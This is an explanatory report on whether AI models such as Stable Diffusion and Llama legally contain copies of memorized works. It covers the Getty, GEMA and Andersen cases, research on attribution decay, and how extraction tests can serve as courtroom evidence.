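Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. They consider a work memorized if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of it almost exactly from the model. US law counts an object as a copy if people can perceive or reproduce the work from it, even if they need a machine to do so. A disk that holds a film is therefore a copy of the film, whatever the file format. If someone can reconstruct the Lotz portrait from Stable Diffusion's weights, the weights also meet the legal definition.

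Extraction evidence is most persuasive when the tester never gave the model the image, because the tester can then answer the objection that the right prompt can get anything out of anything. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that even a toothpick contains the day's *New York Times*, if you measure it precisely enough and translate the numbers into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the text would come from the measuring instructions. The details of the Lotz portrait, however, came from the model. If a method does use the image, as the attack on pruned models does, the tester needs controls to show that the copy didn't come from the input.

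Cooper and Grimmelmann do not conclude that such a model infringes copyright. A court could excuse it as fair use, the flexible US exception for certain unlicensed uses, and they think that would be better than denying that the model contains a copy.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a narrower view. (Cooper is an author of both papers. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including one over Stable Diffusion.) The US statute also requires a copy to be fixed, meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. They illustrate the problem with language models:

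- Given a short passage from the opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generates a near-exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter book, and does so every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model.
- The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Llama had trained on it. The model wrote new text instead, so a court would probably find no copy.
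- Some works appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that the model creates such a copy when it generates it. Otherwise, the model would also have to contain the other 999 outputs.

They admit that the last argument is not conclusive, because a memorized passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still be vastly more likely than any single alternative, and so differ from the other outputs. They also call the result unsatisfying, because whether a model is a copy would depend on the model, the work and the current state of extraction research. They would prefer a rule based on whether the model generates infringing output.

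Their test is harder to apply to image generators. Suppose a prompt produces a portrait on one seed in 1,000. Extracting the portrait by trying random seeds looks laborious, but with a sampler such as DDIM, the same prompt and seed always give the same picture, so anyone can produce it on the first try once someone publishes the seed. The seed is only a few bytes long, so it can't be the source of the portrait. No court has decided whether extraction is straightforward in such a case. A tester should therefore report both the share of seeds that produce the copy and the work it took to find the prompt.

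*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing extraction attacks do not necessarily show that a model contains a copy. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which requires a further step to interpret the signals. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate system reconstructs the picture from the brain scan, whereas in extraction the model under test generates the copy itself. This answer seems right for the Lotz portrait, because generating it requires only a name and the standard software.

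If courts treat weights as copies, developers who publish their weights face the greatest risk of liability, and rights holders could ask a court to order the model destroyed. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might still dismiss a copy as trivial if users can hardly extract it. That would help a hosted service with effective filters more than a developer whose users can remove the filters.

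### What evidence the courts had

Getty Images, a stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned its claims over training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled on 4 November 2025 that an "article" can be intangible under UK copyright law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

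The court had evidence that Stability AI had trained on Getty's pictures. Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment* reports that a few outputs of early versions carried something like Getty's watermark, which led to a limited finding of trade mark infringement. Such a watermark is good evidence of training on Getty's pictures but poor evidence that the model memorized any one of them, because it appears on so many photographs that a model can learn it much as it learns a furnished room repeated across a template family.

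The ruling does not reject extraction evidence. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that the model was a copy or stored copies of its works. Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's statement that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights. This fairly describes most training images, but not a photograph with 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

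Getty has permission to appeal on whether an infringing copy must contain an actual copy. Smith said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). She also required the order to state that the court had not decided the withdrawn claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the arguments). If the court agrees with Getty that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy, evidence that a developer trained on their works may matter more to claimants in England than evidence that the model reproduces them.

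One week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court reached the opposite result about ChatGPT. GEMA, a German music rights society, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics and could show the court lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The court held that memorizing the lyrics created a copy in the model, and that the outputs infringed too. The decision is under appeal. For an image generator, the closest equivalent to GEMA's evidence would be a short prompt that returns the claimant's picture on most seeds.

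The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI and other companies in the United States in 2023. Their original complaint conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. The judge dismissed the claim that the model was an infringing derivative work, meaning an adaptation such as a translation or a film version. Lemley and Cooper explain that US courts require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, so a model is not a derivative work merely because it was trained on a picture.

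The artists then amended their complaint, which now quotes Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's former chief executive, as saying the company had compressed 100 terabytes of data, two billion images, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store them all. The artists also cited research on extraction, and in August 2024 the judge let their copyright claims proceed, leaving the evidence to be considered later. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that litigation over the training of image generators was still going on in September 2026. Lemley and Cooper write that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized.

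A newer suit is mainly about the use of pictures in training. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. For a model trained on LAION data, searching the published list for a company's pictures is a better first step than prompting the model. The developer's own training records would be better evidence, because the developer may have filtered out a listed picture before training. An extraction test becomes useful if a claimant also wants to show that the model or its outputs copy particular photographs.

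### Whether an output infringes

US courts compare an output with the protected parts of the original from the viewpoint of an ordinary observer. No cut-off for SSCD or pixel distance is equivalent to this test. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a case in which the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film, and another in which a longer phrase from a deodorant advertisement got no protection.

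Even a near-perfect copy of a photograph contains elements that the photographer's copyright doesn't cover. In the Lotz portrait, the most noticeable similarities are her face and hair, but Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that any infringement would come from copying the photographer's choices, such as lighting, framing and focal depth. A tester should therefore show the court the two pictures side by side and use similarity scores mainly to explain how the pair was found.

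With a template copy, the prompt may suggest the wrong claimant. For example, the caption for one artist's T-shirt might produce the shop's photograph with a different design on the shirt. The photograph's owner may have a claim, but the artist doesn't, because the output doesn't contain the artist's design. A low similarity score for the whole image doesn't rule out infringement, since copying a small protected part can be enough.

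Developers sometimes blame the user who wrote the prompt for infringing output. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case concerns news articles and the opinion does not bind the court, but a similar judgment would weaken that defence for image generators too.

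### Attribution decay

Defendants are likely to cite a study that Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published on 18 August 2026. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports their main result: most pictures from models trained on large datasets can't be traced to particular training data. As the training set grows, removing any one item changes the output less, a trend Dai and Gifford call attribution decay.

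The obvious way to measure an image's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every image would take far too much computation. MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes the alternative, a purpose-built model called a diffusion ensemble. Dai and Gifford set out the underlying method in an earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024):

1. Divide the training data into different but overlapping parts, and train a separate component of the model on each.
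2. Generate a picture with the components working together.
3. To remove an item, switch off every component that trained on it, and generate the picture again with the others.
4. Repeat this for every item, and compare the new pictures with the original.

The removal is exact because the remaining components were never trained on the item. A few components are enough. For example, if there are 12 components and each artist's work is assigned to six, there are 924 possible combinations, so 744 artists can each have a different one. Switching off one artist's six components leaves every other artist with at least one component trained on their work.

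In the published example, the model was trained on public-domain art by 744 artists. Dai and Gifford generated one picture and then the versions the model would have produced without each artist in turn. The versions looked very similar. Dai told Yavuz that with large datasets, removing any single piece of data doesn't significantly alter the image. The dataset in this example is sorted by artist, so each removal took out all of one artist's work in it.

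These results don't transfer directly to Stable Diffusion. Dai and Gifford acknowledged in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) that the method requires a model designed for it from the start, so nobody can run it on weights that a developer has already released. They tested only pixel-based models that take no prompt, and noted that prompted models like Stable Diffusion do show clear copying. An ensemble may also copy less than a single network, because no image reaches every component. The method could also overstate an item's influence, because switching off components can alter a picture by itself.

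Attribution decay can occur even when a model plainly copies a duplicated image. Suppose the training data contains 100 copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it. Removing any one copy leaves 99, so the output barely changes. Single-removal tests would therefore suggest that the output depends on none of the 100 files, even though it is a near-exact copy of the photograph they all contain. The informative test is to remove all the near-duplicates, or the whole template family, at once. *Guda* (2026) distinguishes the influence of one training sample from that of a group.

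Removing everything filed under an artist's name can also miss copies. Yavuz gives the example of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Even without any of Hockney's own works, a dataset might contain enough parodies and glimpses of the painting for a model to produce something like it. Yavuz suggests a defendant could then argue that there was no infringement. That argument is weak if the output closely reproduces the painting, because copyright protects the work rather than any particular file of it, and UK law expressly covers indirect copying.

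The study is more useful to defendants when an output has no close match in the training data. A claimant will then struggle to prove that the output derives from a particular photograph. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* notes that nearly every proposed licensing scheme has the same difficulty working out which images produced an output. Press coverage, as summarized in MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*, stressed that a model can imitate an artist's style without that artist's work. This matters less in court because copyright generally doesn't protect style.

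Dai himself noted an irony for anyone who regards training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

### From known images to a claimant's works

The known images prove that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce particular photographs, which refutes a general claim that the model stores only broad patterns. They are weak evidence about whether it can reproduce anyone else's photographs, since researchers chose these images for the list because the model copies them.

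In a large search of Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues extracted about one in 3,700 of the heavily duplicated images they tried. As a rough estimate, if the same rate applied to 100,000 car photographs, the model would reproduce about 27. The true number could be zero if the photographs rarely recur on the web. It could also be higher than 27, because the search used a strict pixel threshold and could miss template copies, which are a real possibility if many of the cars were photographed in the same studio.

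If a model reproduces none of the known images, that is just as weak as a defence. A list compiled from one model is a poor guide to what an unrelated model has memorized, so a model can reproduce nothing on the list and still reproduce the claimant's work. Even a direct search for the claimant's works can't prove that the model contains none of them, because a better method may find copies later. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls buried by Vesuvius, which held their text for centuries before anyone could read them.

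The parties should test the claimant's own works. A random sample gives the fairest estimate of how many works in a whole catalogue were memorized. If an expert tests 1,000 of 100,000 photographs and extracts none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the memorized share is about 0.3%, or 300 photographs, assuming the search would have found every memorized photograph in the sample. A claimant who needs only one strong example should instead start with the photographs that appear most often online, using their original captions as prompts.

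Controls need to resemble the works in dispute. For books, Lemley and Cooper describe using sequels published after a model's training, which it can't have memorized. A car photographer could use pictures of cars released after the generator was trained, taken in the same studio and given the same kind of caption. If the generated pictures resemble these as closely as they resemble the older photographs, the similarity probably comes from the studio style.

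The expert should also keep every output, including the failures. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copied articles, OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had picked its examples from many attempts. With a full log, the court can see whether a copy appeared on nine seeds out of ten or one in 10,000. That frequency may decide the case if judges adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper expect.
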